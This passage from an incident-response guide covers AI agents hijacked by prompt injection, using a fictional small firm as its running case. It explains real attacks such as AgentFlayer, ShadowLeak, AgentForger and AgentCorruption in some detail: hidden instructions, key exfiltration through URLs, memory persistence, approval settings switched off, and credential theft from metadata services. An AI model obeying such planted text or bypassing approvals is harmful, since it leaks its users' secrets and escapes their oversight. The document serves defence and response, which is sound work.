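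Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2025, describes an attack on ChatGPT's connectors. A user uploads a document that contains instructions in tiny white type and asks for a summary. ChatGPT instead searches the user's connected Google Drive for API keys and places them in the address of an image. OpenAI's existing check on such addresses blocked the first attempt. The researchers then chose an image in Microsoft's cloud storage, which the check accepted, and read the keys in the storage account's log.

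The Decoder reports in *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* that OpenAI quickly patched the technique, but that the underlying method remained possible. The attack could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents, but a key is small enough to extract. Neither Zenity nor The Decoder reports any instructions to customers.

**ShadowLeak** affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a user who connects Deep Research to Gmail and asks it to research the day's emails. One email contains hidden instructions to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and open a URL that includes them. In the other two attacks, the user's own software loaded the image, but here the agent opened the URL from OpenAI's servers, where a customer's security tools could not see the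 request.

Radware says the final version of its email worked every time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which reprints much of the same email, reports a 50% success rate in testing with one particular user request. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. In The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the report and spoke of improving safeguards but did not ask customers to do anything. Radware had seen no real attacks.

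All three repairs left the general weakness in place. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products". After the ShadowLeak fix, Radware found another way to get data out of ChatGPT and reported it on 26 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, almost twelve weeks later, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*.

In January 2026 OpenAI described a broader safeguard. Its agents may load a web address automatically only if an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address. Otherwise the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. An address containing a freshly stolen key would normally fail this test, even on a trusted website. OpenAI calls the work "an ongoing security engineering problem, not a one-time fix". The safeguard covers only leaks through web addresses, so an agent with permission to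 send email could still leak the key in a message.

### Who argues for this view and who only implies it

Kale argues that an agent whose credentials are narrow, short-lived and properly delegated can still do something nobody asked for. He applies this to a 2026 flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, where the patch closed one route for stealing data but did not fix Hardy's problem.

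Dantuluri and Sundi make a related distinction in their list of defences, where they match automatic key replacement only to token theft. They match quick revocation of access to confused deputies, among other threats, because an agent cannot misuse authority it no longer has. Their scheme therefore supports taking access away from a hijacked agent but gives no reason to expect that a new key will fix it.

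Kale, David C, and Dantuluri and Sundi write mainly about how to build agents. They only indirectly support the conclusion that a firm may leave an agent's tokens alone after a real hijack, though that conclusion is reasonable when the tokens never leaked.

Vendors imply the same conclusion when they patch the assistant without asking customers to rotate credentials. Microsoft did this again in 2026. *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* says Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw and there is "no action for users of this service to take". *CVE-2026-42824*, on another Copilot flaw, has the same wording.

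This is weaker support than it looks. In both notices the sentence answers a question about why there is no update to install, which is normal for software that runs on Microsoft's own servers. EchoLeak, AgentFlayer and ShadowLeak were also researchers' demonstrations with no known victims, so the vendors knew of no exposed keys to warn customers about. When thieves took data through Drift, the companies involved revoked tokens and told customers to replace secrets. The vendors' practice therefore shows how they handle a flaw reported in time, but it isn't guidance for a firm when the contracts have already been sent to a stranger.

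### The keys that left

AgentFlayer also provides the best argument against this view. The attack sent API keys from Google Drive to a log that the researchers controlled, although it did not expose the token that connected ChatGPT to the Drive. Anyone who could read the log could use the keys. OpenAI's patch stops future documents from sending keys out by that route, but a key that has already leaked belongs to another service, which will accept it until the key's owner replaces it.

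The flaw-in-a-program view is right about the token the agent used, but not about the secrets it read. A firm has to work out which secrets those were and rotate them, however it classifies the hijack. At Larkmoor, this means rotating the database password.

A firm also needs some reason to believe that the agent's credentials did not leak, which depends on where the software keeps them. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a design in which the agent only names the service it wants and a separate system attaches the credential to the request. They looked for the credential in places where code running for an agent might find it, including stored files and the headers of the code's own requests, and tried to make the system send it to unrelated websites. The design passed all 16 checks. The researchers were testing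 their own company's product, and 16 checks are few, but a firm using such a design has decent grounds for thinking that planted text could not have extracted the credential.

Without that separation, the assumption is much riskier. In Zenity's demonstration on Amazon's platform, a planted prompt made an agent reveal its own cloud credentials. Kenney and colleagues don't consider their design sufficient, because an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive action that its permissions allow. They say a firm still needs narrow permissions and credential rotation.

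The connector holds Larkmoor's mailbox token, and the manager can ask the vendor whether the agent could ever read it. If the vendor clearly says no, revoking the grant mainly keeps the agent out of the mailbox until the firm has removed the file and narrowed the scopes. The code host's key is in the assistant's settings, and nobody at the firm knows whether the agent can open them, so Larkmoor should replace that key even if the hijack began as a confused deputy.

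## The case for cleaning the agent's memory and instructions as well as its credentials

Larkmoor's assistant keeps notes on staff preferences from one conversation to the next. The paragraph in the supplier's file could have included an instruction to add a note that copies of signed contracts go to an outside archive address. By Friday the firm has removed the file, replaced the code host's key and reconnected the mailbox with new tokens. On Monday the manager asks the assistant to send a signed contract to a customer. It reads its notes and sends the contract to both the customer and the stranger.

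Some people compare a hijacked agent to an infected computer. Giving the agent new tokens does not remove an attacker's note from its memory, just as changing the owner's password does not remove a virus from a laptop. On this view, the firm must also clean everything the agent will read or run next time, including its memory, the documents it searches, its tool settings, its scheduled tasks and sometimes other agents.

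### Planted text as malware

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) use "promptware" for text, images or audio that exploit an application's language model to do what malware does. They argue that comparing it to SQL injection understates the danger, because an attacker who plants text can use every permission and tool the application has, not just one database.

They divide an attack into seven stages:

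1. **Initial access.** The planted text gets into the material the model reads.
2. **Privilege escalation.** The text gets the model to do something its training or its developer's instructions forbid, which is commonly known as jailbreaking. The account gains no new rights.
3. **Reconnaissance.** Following the text, the model looks for files, tools and other agents within its reach.
4. **Persistence.** The text, or an instruction derived from it, is stored where a later session will read it.
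5. **Command and control.** The agent keeps fetching new instructions, so the outsider can change its orders after the break-in.
6. **Lateral movement.** The text spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. **Actions on objective.** The agent steals data, makes a payment or runs the outsider's code.

An attack can skip stages. Larkmoor's assistant had permission to search and send mail, so the outsider may not have needed a jailbreak.

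The persistence of injected text matters most to responders. Text in the agent's own memory enters every later conversation, while text in a document, email or calendar invitation can take effect again only if a later request retrieves it. The model will certainly receive the remembered text again but may not obey it, so Brodt and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that memory "guarantees" reactivation. They themselves list the outcome of a prompt injection as non-deterministic when they compare it with SQL injection.

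The paper's evidence is a table of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. According to the abstract, at least 21 went through four or more stages. The introduction gives 15, but the table supports the higher number. Only 17 of the 36 show persistence: nine in material the agent might retrieve, six in memory or similar lasting storage, one in a code repository and one within a single session. The other 19 apparently left nothing to clean. These are prominent cases, largely researchers' demonstrations, so the proportions are a poor guide to real attacks. Still, the cases suggest that responders should check for leftovers without assuming they will find any.

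Some of the 17 would have survived a change of credentials. In October 2024 a researcher stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it fetch fresh commands from a page on GitHub. An earlier demonstration, the Morris II worm, made email assistants copy planted text into outgoing messages, where other people's assistants would read it. SecurityBrief UK reports that Radware's ZombieAgent, the successor to ShadowLeak, could plant rules in an agent's long-term memory or working notes.

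### AgentForger

An outsider can also leave behind an entire agent. ChatGPT Workspace Agents lets employees build an agent by describing it in a conversation, connect it to services such as Outlook and Slack, and run it on a schedule. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes a flaw that let an outsider build one by getting an employee to click a link. The employee had to be logged in to ChatGPT and have already connected at least one service. The link contained instructions, which the page submitted to the agent builder as if the employee had typed them.

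In the demonstration, the builder created an agent from a ready-made template and attached connectors that the employee had authorised earlier, so no consent screen appeared. It changed Outlook's approval setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask" and published the agent. It also achieved persistence by adding several hourly schedules, staggered so that the agent ran every five minutes. The employee's mailbox served as the command-and-control channel. On each run, the agent looked there for messages from the outsider, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results.

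In Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2*, the agent responded to test orders by mapping the company's staff and projects, finding a file of employees' pay, collecting passwords from Slack messages and sending colleagues a phishing link in Teams under the employee's name. Such phishing could create further forged agents, according to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026).

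Resetting the employee's password might leave such an agent running. The company's workspace stores the agent, which runs without the employee clicking anything or keeping a page open. Its connectors rely on OAuth grants the employee gave earlier, not on the password. Zenity does not report testing a reset, so this is an inference from the design. Revoking the Outlook grant would stop the agent from receiving its orders. But the agent, its schedules and its "Never ask" setting would remain, and the agent might resume work once the employee reconnected Outlook.

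Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026 and says OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* gives the same dates, and TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says nobody detected any abuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) mention neither the flaw nor the fix in their entries from 2 June to 22 July. The 8 June entry introduces settings for when ChatGPT asks before using connected apps, but does not link them to AgentForger. The evidence for the repair is therefore mainly Zenity's word. Zenity sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound serious, but it has little reason to credit OpenAI with a repair it didn't make.

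Removing part of a link stops new forgeries but would not in itself delete an agent that an earlier link created, so companies that used Workspace Agents before 8 June have reason to check their list of agents. Someone who looks may be able to find a forged agent, although SecurityWeek calls it invisible. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says administrators can retrieve the full configuration of every agent and a record of every change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes a "Built by me" list, where employees should be able to spot agents they didn't make.

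The same help page warns that deleting an agent is permanent, so a company that finds a forged agent should suspend it first, then copy its instructions and schedules before deleting it. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* says administrators can suspend agents.

### Containment by type of system

CoSAI's framework gives different containment steps for different kinds of AI system. The right-hand column explains what each does about planted text.

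| Type of system | Containment | Effect on planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Check inputs, filter content, make the model's output less random | Blocks some of the text, but removes none of it |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history | Stops text from one session reaching the next |
| Model that searches documents | Quarantine the data source, check what the search returns | Keeps the model from retrieving the text again |
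| Agent with tools | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check that permissions are minimal | Limits what the agent can do if it obeys |
| Agent that also searches documents | Combine the measures, with attention to the connections between parts | Covers both retrieval and action |

Larkmoor's assistant has a memory, searches documents and uses tools, so it needs nearly all of these measures.

CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies, including the state of the document index, before starting containment. Purging a conversation history removes planted text but also destroys the record of what the agent read and sent.

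The framework's sample playbooks describe how to do the cleaning. For a poisoned memory, responders block access to the affected part, give analysts a snapshot, compare suspect entries with earlier harmless ones, and delete or relabel the bad ones. They also reset the agent if the attack changed how it plans its work. If an outsider has tampered with the tags on a document in a searchable collection, responders remove the document from the index, have a person review it, and then rebuild the index. Because the index is a separate, searchable representation of the documents, deleting a file from its folder may leave its text in the index until someone rebuilds it.

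Both playbooks begin with software that flags suspicious entries, and both end if it flags nothing. This is reasonable for routine monitoring, but Larkmoor already knows that an outsider steered its assistant on Tuesday, so it should not treat a lack of flags as proof that the memory is clean.

### Rebuilding everything that can change

Satoshi Matsuoka of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan proposes a more thorough remedy in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. After a compromise, the firm would rebuild every part of the agent system that keeps its contents between sessions, including memory, add-ons and configuration.

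Matsuoka imagines an organisation that runs the same coding agent on laptops, test machines and cloud servers. A popular add-on or a shared memory record contains a dormant rule, and months later an ordinary-looking email triggers it. Agents with enough access then delete code and backups. Removing the email or replacing the model would leave the rule in the add-on or memory record. Restoring a backup made while the rule was dormant may bring it back, and if the agents could write to the backups, the restoration may fail altogether. A rebuild therefore needs a known-good source that predates the attack or that the agents could not alter.

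This scenario is hypothetical. Researchers have demonstrated its components separately, but Matsuoka found no public record, as of 5 August 2026, of an attack that combined them all. The case for rebuilding every part depends on how the parts interact, and a firm with one assistant and a dozen employees has far fewer interactions.

Matsuoka also calculates how planted text might spread between two kinds of agents. In a simplified version with mail agents and coding agents, each infected agent passes the text on average to 0.5 others of its own kind and 0.6 of the other kind. The spread would die out within either kind alone, because 0.5 is less than one, but with both kinds each infection leads to 1.1 more and the text keeps spreading. In Matsuoka's example the corresponding figure is 1.092, and it falls to 0.381 when the organisation isolates the agents and limits what they can store. The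 inputs are made up, so the result can't predict how fast a real outbreak would spread, but it shows how a newly cleaned agent could catch the same text again from one that nobody cleaned.

### What Larkmoor should inspect

The staff copy the assistant's memory, settings and schedules to add to the evidence they saved on Thursday. They then clean the assistant, starting with anything that could run without a person and finishing with material that matters only when an agent reads it.

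1. **Schedules and triggers.** The administrator looks for any job that someone or something created or changed since Tuesday. A schedule may have instructions of its own. In ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, OpenAI's help page shows separate fields for extra instructions on each schedule and each Slack channel, so reading only the agent's main instructions could miss them.
2. **Other agents.** Every agent in the firm's account should have an owner who remembers creating it.
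3. **Standing instructions and approval settings.** The administrator compares these with an older version and checks whether any "ask first" setting has been switched off.
4. **Memory.** The manager reads the notes, especially those that mention outside addresses, payments or exceptions to normal practice. If several people use the assistant, each may have a separate memory. OpenAI's Workspace Agents keep one per user in ChatGPT and one per channel in Slack.
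5. **Documents and their index.** The supplier's file may have copies, and the assistant's comparison may quote the planted paragraph. The firm removes them all and then rebuilds the index.
6. **Tools and add-ons.** The developer compares each tool's description and code with the publisher's version.
7. **Whatever the assistant wrote.** Sent emails, shared documents and code could carry the paragraph to someone else's agent. If the firm finds it there, the recipients need a warning.

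Before reconnecting the mailbox, the firm tests the assistant on harmless documents with sending disabled. CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the original attack, and Larkmoor could ask the vendor to do this.

### Whether a memory can be certified clean

A sceptic could object that the manager cannot know when to stop reading, because malicious notes can look ordinary. "Copy signed contracts to the archive" is a normal office rule, and the archive's address may be the only thing wrong with it. A rule can also have no effect until several conditions occur together. Matsuoka points out that there are too many combinations of conditions for testing to cover, and that they depend on the system around the model as well as the model itself.

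Users may not be able to see everything an agent remembers. On 25 June 2026 OpenAI announced an improved memory for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu that draws on past chats as well as saved notes. It includes a summary for users to review, but OpenAI says the summary may leave out things ChatGPT can remember or refer to. If a user deletes a bad note but not the conversation that produced it, ChatGPT could therefore draw on that conversation again.

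The objection rules out certifying an old memory, but a firm can discard that memory and start with an empty one, as companies often erase an infected laptop instead of hunting for every malicious file. This is easy for Larkmoor because its assistant's notes are mostly about writing style and meeting times, and the manager can retype the useful ones in an hour. ChatGPT users can also turn memory off or delete a chat that it refers to.

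Discarding everything loses much more useful information when an agent has spent months recording customers' cases. The firm might then rebuild the memory from original records and keep only notes with a traceable source. Keeping all notes from before the known attack is riskier, because Tuesday's file may not have been the first to carry planted text. The firm also has to clean the documents before the agent uses them to refill its memory, or the planted text could get back in.

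### Adding the work to the account response

Most of this work fits into the account-compromise procedure. The step for stopping the agent now includes stopping its schedules and looking for agents nobody recognises. The step for saving evidence already covers memory. The main addition is rebuilding whatever the agent will read before it returns to service. The firm still has to deal with credentials, because clearing the agent's memory does not invalidate the database password in the stranger's inbox. Whether revocation shuts an outsider out is a separate problem.

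Larkmoor has one administrator and one developer, and on Thursday afternoon they don't have time to change passwords and read the assistant's notes at once. They should change the database password first, because the stranger could use it immediately, while a note in the paused assistant's memory has no effect until the assistant restarts. They should not delay the check for schedules and unfamiliar agents, which takes a few minutes, because a forgotten schedule could run while everyone believes the assistant is off.

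The harder disagreement is over when to reconnect the assistant. Under the account procedure, staff could reconnect it on Friday, once the firm has finished the eight steps. Under the infected-machine view, it would stay disconnected until somebody has rebuilt its memory and index. Rebuilding them may take a large company days, and the analysts who would do it may be busy searching for stolen data. Meanwhile, the company could leave the old agent switched off and give staff a new one with an empty memory and read-only access to a few checked folders.

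## How far the hijacked agent's access reached

On Thursday afternoon, Larkmoor's administrator knows that the contracts and one settings file have left the firm, but not what else the outsider could have read or used since Tuesday. If the administrator underestimates that access, the outsider may keep a working password for months, but overestimating it would mean the twelve-person firm spends days replacing keys that nobody outside could have seen.

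### Four kinds of exposure

A hijack can expose a firm in four ways, and each needs a different response.

| What the outsider did | Test | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Used the agent's access | Suspicious requests in the service's records match steps in the agent's own history | Pause the agent, cut its permissions, review what it read and sent |
| Took the agent's credentials | The service recorded requests that the agent's history lacks, or the agent could read its own credentials | Revoke the credentials and look for requests from other machines |
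| Took other secrets from data the agent could read | A scan of that data finds passwords or keys that still work | Rotate each one at the service that issued it |
| Used those secrets to go further | The systems that the secrets open show activity nobody at the firm can explain | Treat each of those systems as a new break-in with a reach of its own |

Several rows can apply to one hijack. At Larkmoor, the outsider certainly used the agent's access and took another secret, the customer database password. Nobody knows yet whether they also took the code host's key or logged in to the database.

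To look for stolen credentials, the administrator compares a service's log of requests with the assistant's own history. If the mail service logged 43 requests with the assistant's token on Tuesday, for example, but the assistant's history accounts for only 40, the other three may be harmless retries, or someone may have sent them from another machine. To help decide, the administrator can compare the requests' network addresses with those of the servers the vendor says the assistant uses. For agents on Amazon's cloud, detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* provides a ready-made rule for the monitoring product Elastic. The rule needs Amazon's activity logs, and firms may have to adapt it to their own naming.

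The firm should assume that any token the agent could have read was stolen. Matching records don't prove that a token is safe, since a thief may be waiting to use it.

To find other secrets, the firm scans everything the agent could open, since planted text can tell an agent to look for keys, as AgentFlayer's did. Some scanners test each key they find with the service that issued it. They often can't test the password to an internal database, so Larkmoor should treat such a password as valid until the developer has checked it.

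Evidence that someone has used a secret is in the system that the secret opens, even if the agent never accessed that system. If Larkmoor finds an unexplained login to the customer database, it has to work out what someone logged in there could read and use.

### Reach as a graph

A list of the agent's permissions is a poor estimate of its reach, because one permission can lead to access that isn't on the list. For example, the code host's key opens a repository that contains a database password. A directed graph can record such chains. Its nodes (points) are identities, secrets and data stores, and an edge (a one-way arrow) runs from *u* to *v* if whoever controls *u* can read or use *v*.

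Let *S* be the credentials the agent started with. The reach *R* consists of *S* and every node *v* that satisfies two conditions:

- A path *s* → … → *v* leads to it from some credential *s* in *S*.
- The outsider could have taken each step of that path, in order, during the exposure window.

Responders can do the calculation on paper. They start with *S*, add every node one edge away from any node in the set, and repeat until a round adds nothing new.

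The exposure window opens when the agent could first have read the planted text, and it closes at a different time for each edge. Pausing the assistant on Thursday closed the edges that depend on it. The edge from the database password to the database stays open until the developer changes the password, because the stranger has a copy of it. If a developer saves a new key in a repository on Friday, after the firm has cut off the old access, that key is out of reach. A key someone deleted from a file last year may still be within reach, because code hosts keep old versions of files.

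Permissions that look harmless when reviewed one at a time can be dangerous in combination. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) reports a test at a company that used AWS, Amazon's cloud service. An automated attacker built by Skyhawk Security started with low-privilege access and took over the company's whole AWS organisation. According to Skyhawk, the company had already trimmed its permissions, and every permission the attacker used was valid and intended. Skyhawk sells the tool, and outsiders can't check the result because the company is unnamed.

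### Larkmoor's reach in numbers

Larkmoor and its figures are fictional. The figures start from three connectors, and the developer runs a secret scanner over everything each connector could open.

| Connector | Scope | Readable items | Possible keys | Live keys | What the live keys open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read and send mail | 18,400 messages | 11 | 3 | Courier account, web host, newsletter service |
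| Document store | Four shared folders | 2,300 files | 4 | 1 | Web host |
| Code host | Everything the developer can open | 6,100 files in 14 repositories | 16 | 5 | Customer database (two logins), backup storage, payment provider, newsletter service |
| Total | | 26,800 items | 31 | 9 | Six different systems |

Of the 31 possible keys, 22 are expired or sample text. The nine live keys open six systems because some systems have more than one key.

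The graph continues past those six systems. The backup storage contains an old export of the firm's settings, where the scanner finds a tenth live key, which opens the accounting system. A scanner misses edges that don't involve a stored key. For example, Larkmoor's payroll service resets a forgotten password by sending a link to the manager's mailbox, without asking for a second proof of identity. An outsider who steered the assistant could have requested a reset and had the assistant read out the link.

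The assistant's settings page listed three connections, but the agent's full reach was 24 nodes: three starting credentials, three data stores, ten live keys and eight further systems.

One way to shrink this graph is to narrow a key's scope before a hijacking, which removes an edge. If the code host's key had opened only the one repository that the assistant needed for its work, and that repository had contained no live keys, the assistant could not have reached the five keys in the code. It also could not have reached the customer database, the payment provider, the backup storage or, through the backup storage, the accounting system. It could still have reached the newsletter service, because an old email contains another key to it.

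Investigators can remove an edge afterwards if a log shows that nobody used it. Suppose the code host records every file opened with the assistant's key, and between Tuesday and Thursday the record shows only the settings file, which contains one of the two database logins. Larkmoor can then take the other four keys in the code off its list.

| Situation | Live keys | Further systems | All nodes |
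|---|---|---|---|
| What the permissions allowed | 10 | 8 | 24 |
| Key limited to one repository | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Log shows only the settings file | 5 | 5 | 16 |

This only works if the log is complete. If the log shows that someone copied a whole repository, every key in that repository goes back on the list. The mail provider in this example can't say which messages the assistant opened, so the three keys in the mailbox and the payroll service stay on the list.

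Larkmoor should replace the five remaining keys on Thursday, starting with the database password. Replacing the other five on Friday would also be sensible, since each replacement takes about ten minutes and the log may have a gap. A firm would have more reason to rely on a good log if replacing a key would stop a factory or a payment system.

### AgentCorruption

Other agents can also be nodes, as they were in AgentCorruption, a demonstration Zenity published on 8 October 2026. It ran on Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for company agents.

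Each agent on the platform runs in its own small virtual machine. The machine has a metadata service, an internal address where software can collect temporary credentials for the agent's role. In AWS, a role is an identity with a set of permissions that software can take on. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how researchers built a simple agent with an ordinary tool for web requests, then asked it in a single chat message to fetch its credentials and send them to a server they controlled. The agent did so, which gave them the credentials themselves and not just use of the agent's access. The attack worked equally well with a command-line tool.

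The role determined how far the researchers could go from there. The table below lists what AWS's default role allowed across the agent's account and region. The last column compares it with the sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* (as of 3 December 2026) for agents that run from a container image, which is a package of a program and its files.

| Permission in the old default role | What the researchers did with it | In AWS's sample role |
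|---|---|---|
| List groups of logs | Found every agent in the region and the identifiers of their memories | Yes |
| Read all container images | Downloaded other agents' source code and anything packaged with it | Yes |
| Call any agent | Gave instructions to internal agents that were never meant to be public | No |
| List sessions and events | Read private conversations of all users | No |
| Create and delete events | Changed other agents' conversation history and long-term memory | No |
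| Fetch stored secrets | Collected API keys and OAuth secrets for connected services | No |

The last permission extends the agent's reach beyond Amazon. An attacker who hijacks an agent that only answers questions on a public website might get the secrets of an internal finance agent, and use them to reach whatever service the finance agent uses. The researchers also wrote instructions into other agents' memories, telling those agents to fetch further instructions from an outside address before every answer.

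Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the broad permissions before Zenity did, and reported a similar problem to AWS on 17 November 2025. It looked at the roles that AWS's starter toolkit creates automatically, and called the result "Agent God Mode". In its attack, an outsider uses a hijacked agent's role to download another agent's container image, finds the identifier of that agent's memory in a file inside the image, and uses the identifier to read or alter the memory. The outsider needs the identifier to know which memory to ask for, even though it is not a password. A responder's graph should therefore include such identifiers where they are the only thing an outsider still needs to reach the data.

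Unit 42 also found a way for an agent to gain more permissions. AgentCore agents can run code in a separate tool called a code interpreter, which has its own role. The default permissions let any agent use any interpreter in the account. If an interpreter had wider permissions than the agent, the agent could use them by running code there.

*AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) turns these findings into a repeatable test using two agents created for it. One request to the second agent's memory returned its conversation history, including API credentials. The attack itself took less than a minute. Torkura's company sells such tests, but the result agrees with separate findings by Unit 42 and Zenity.

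A firm could have removed few of these edges by checking its logs. Torkura found that AWS's activity log records the management of AgentCore resources by default, but not reads of an agent's memory or calls to other agents. A customer has to turn on logging for those in advance. Without it, the firm would see no record of a memory read whether or not one took place, so it would have to keep the edge in its graph. The Elastic rule mentioned earlier uses the same log, so it would miss these requests too.

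### Default permissions and AWS's response

AWS does not consider AgentCorruption a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior". The company had told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles have a flat structure, do not follow the principle of least privilege, and "should never be used in a production system". It then added a warning to its documentation. In June 2026 AWS also warned that the policies its AgentCore command-line tool creates are for development and testing.

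AWS changed the platform as well, though slowly. Cornelißen gives the dates as Zenity recorded them:

- **25 December 2025:** Zenity reports that an agent can reach the metadata service.
- **12 January 2026:** Zenity reports the broad default role.
- **14 February:** AgentCore moves to a newer version of the metadata service, which makes the credentials harder to obtain.
- **12 April:** AWS closes the first report as "informative".
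- **22 June:** Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged.
- **29 September:** Zenity finds that the role can no longer call other agents, read private conversations or fetch stored secrets.

Narrowing the default role removed the most damaging access for anyone who receives the new default, including people who never read AWS's warning. AWS has a reasonable argument that customers choose their agents' permissions and that its documentation told them to choose carefully. But developers in a hurry tend to keep the default, and a warning does not change what a hijacked agent can open.

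Responders should read the policy attached to their own agent during the exposure window, because a role created before the change may still have its old permissions and AWS's sample is only a starting point. The sample role lets an agent read all container images and obtain a token for a user by supplying that user's identifier, without proof that the user has signed in. AWS recommends that production systems explicitly deny the token permission where they can verify a sign-in instead. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS has previewed separate identities for agents. Giving each agent its own narrow role limits the damage to that agent, even if an outsider obtains its credentials.

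### The Vercel breach

In AgentCorruption every node belonged to one AWS account. The breach that the web hosting company Vercel (2026) disclosed in April 2026 crossed several organisations. Vercel's account gives this path:

1. The attacker compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used.
2. With that access, the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account.
3. The Google account led to the employee's Vercel account.
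4. From the Vercel account the attacker moved into one of Vercel's internal environments.
5. There the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it runs.

The breach began with stolen credentials, not a hijacked agent. Vercel says that Context.ai's Google OAuth app was compromised, possibly affecting hundreds of its users at many organisations, and mentions no planted text or manipulated model. It doesn't explain how the attacker got into Context.ai, or how access to the app became control of an employee's whole Google account. A hijacked agent with permission only to read mail might not have been able to take over the account. The breach is therefore good evidence of how far an attacker can move from one compromised system to the next, but little evidence of how often a hijacked agent would start such an attack.

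The attacker decrypted environment variables that Vercel calls "non-sensitive", meaning that its systems could turn them back into readable text. The label is misleading, because Vercel's list of values to replace includes API keys, database credentials and signing keys. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it back. In the graph, that setting removes the edge from Vercel's environment to the secret. For variables without that setting, the path continued into systems that had no connection with Context.ai and that neither the employee nor Vercel controlled.

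Vercel told customers to rotate their secrets before deleting a project or an account, because deletion would not stop a copied secret from working.

Vercel initially identified a limited group of affected customers, but this estimate of the reach was too small. When its investigators searched more widely through network requests and records of who had read environment variables, they found a small number of additional accounts. They also found customer accounts with signs of a compromise that seemed unrelated to the April incident and apparently had not started at Vercel. Suspicious activity at a node within reach is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the same outsider caused it.

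Vercel also found no tampering with the software packages it publishes on npm, a public library from which developers install code. It checked them with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket. Tampering with these packages could have spread the attack to many more companies. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October, almost six months after its first notice.

### Credential vaults

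AgentCorruption depended on software collecting the agent's credentials from inside the machine where the agent ran. A credential vault is meant to prevent this by attaching credentials to requests after they leave that machine.

Kenney and colleagues included this route in their 16 checks of such a vault. On 27 September 2026 they ran code in the environment their company's product gives agents, in two experiments, each with one connector. The code could read 20 environment variables, none of which looked like a credential. It found nothing in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials. Requests to Amazon's and Google's cloud metadata services got no answer within six seconds. Kenney and colleagues treat this as a sign that the services were unreachable during the test, not as proof of isolation.

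The experiments needed a request that was supposed to succeed, because a machine with no internet connection would also have leaked nothing. The code asked GitHub for the signed-in user's details and received them, although it held no credential itself. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive got no credential from it. When the code contacted OpenAI's service, which had no connector, the service rejected the request for lack of authentication.

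The second connector, for a service that supplies economic data, didn't work because the central credential vault was set up incorrectly. The vault put the key in the request's header, while the service required it in the web address. No key leaked, but an agent that needed the data would have had to do without it.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of one to five. Three of the scores show where a vault helps:

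| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connector has more permission than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is what we would expect from the graph. A vault removes the edge from the agent to its own credential but leaves the edges from the connector to the data. Even with a vault, Larkmoor's assistant could have opened the settings file, read the database password and sent it to the stranger, because the password was stored there as ordinary text. The vault would only have removed the firm's doubt about the code host's key.

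The experiments left some routes to the credential untested. For instance, a service might redirect a request to another site, or an outsider might control the service that the connector is meant to reach. A firm that relies on a vault after a hijack should ask its vendor about both.

### Access that passes from one agent to another

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents, and each handover adds access paths. If Larkmoor's assistant had asked a second agent to compare the two specifications and passed on its own credentials, that agent could have opened the mailbox and all 14 repositories, although it needed only two files. An outsider who planted text in either file would then have gained the same access.

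Dantuluri and Sundi examined whether common software for building agents prevents this. They set out eight requirements and compared them with the default settings of three frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and with the access rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The frameworks met none of the requirements, and MCP did somewhat better.

| Requirement | MCP |
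|---|---|
| Every step traces back to a person's consent | Partly |
| Each handover can only narrow the access | No |
| A credential works only for its intended holder | Partly |
| Credentials are short-lived | Yes |
| Keys rotate automatically | Partly |
| Revocation quickly reaches every checkpoint | Partly |
| A complete, tamper-evident record exists | No |
| Something other than the model decides what to allow | Partly |

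MCP doesn't require an agent to reduce its access when it passes work on, and this gap matters most for how far a hijacked agent can reach. MCP does tie each token to a particular server, so a token for the document store should not open the mailbox.

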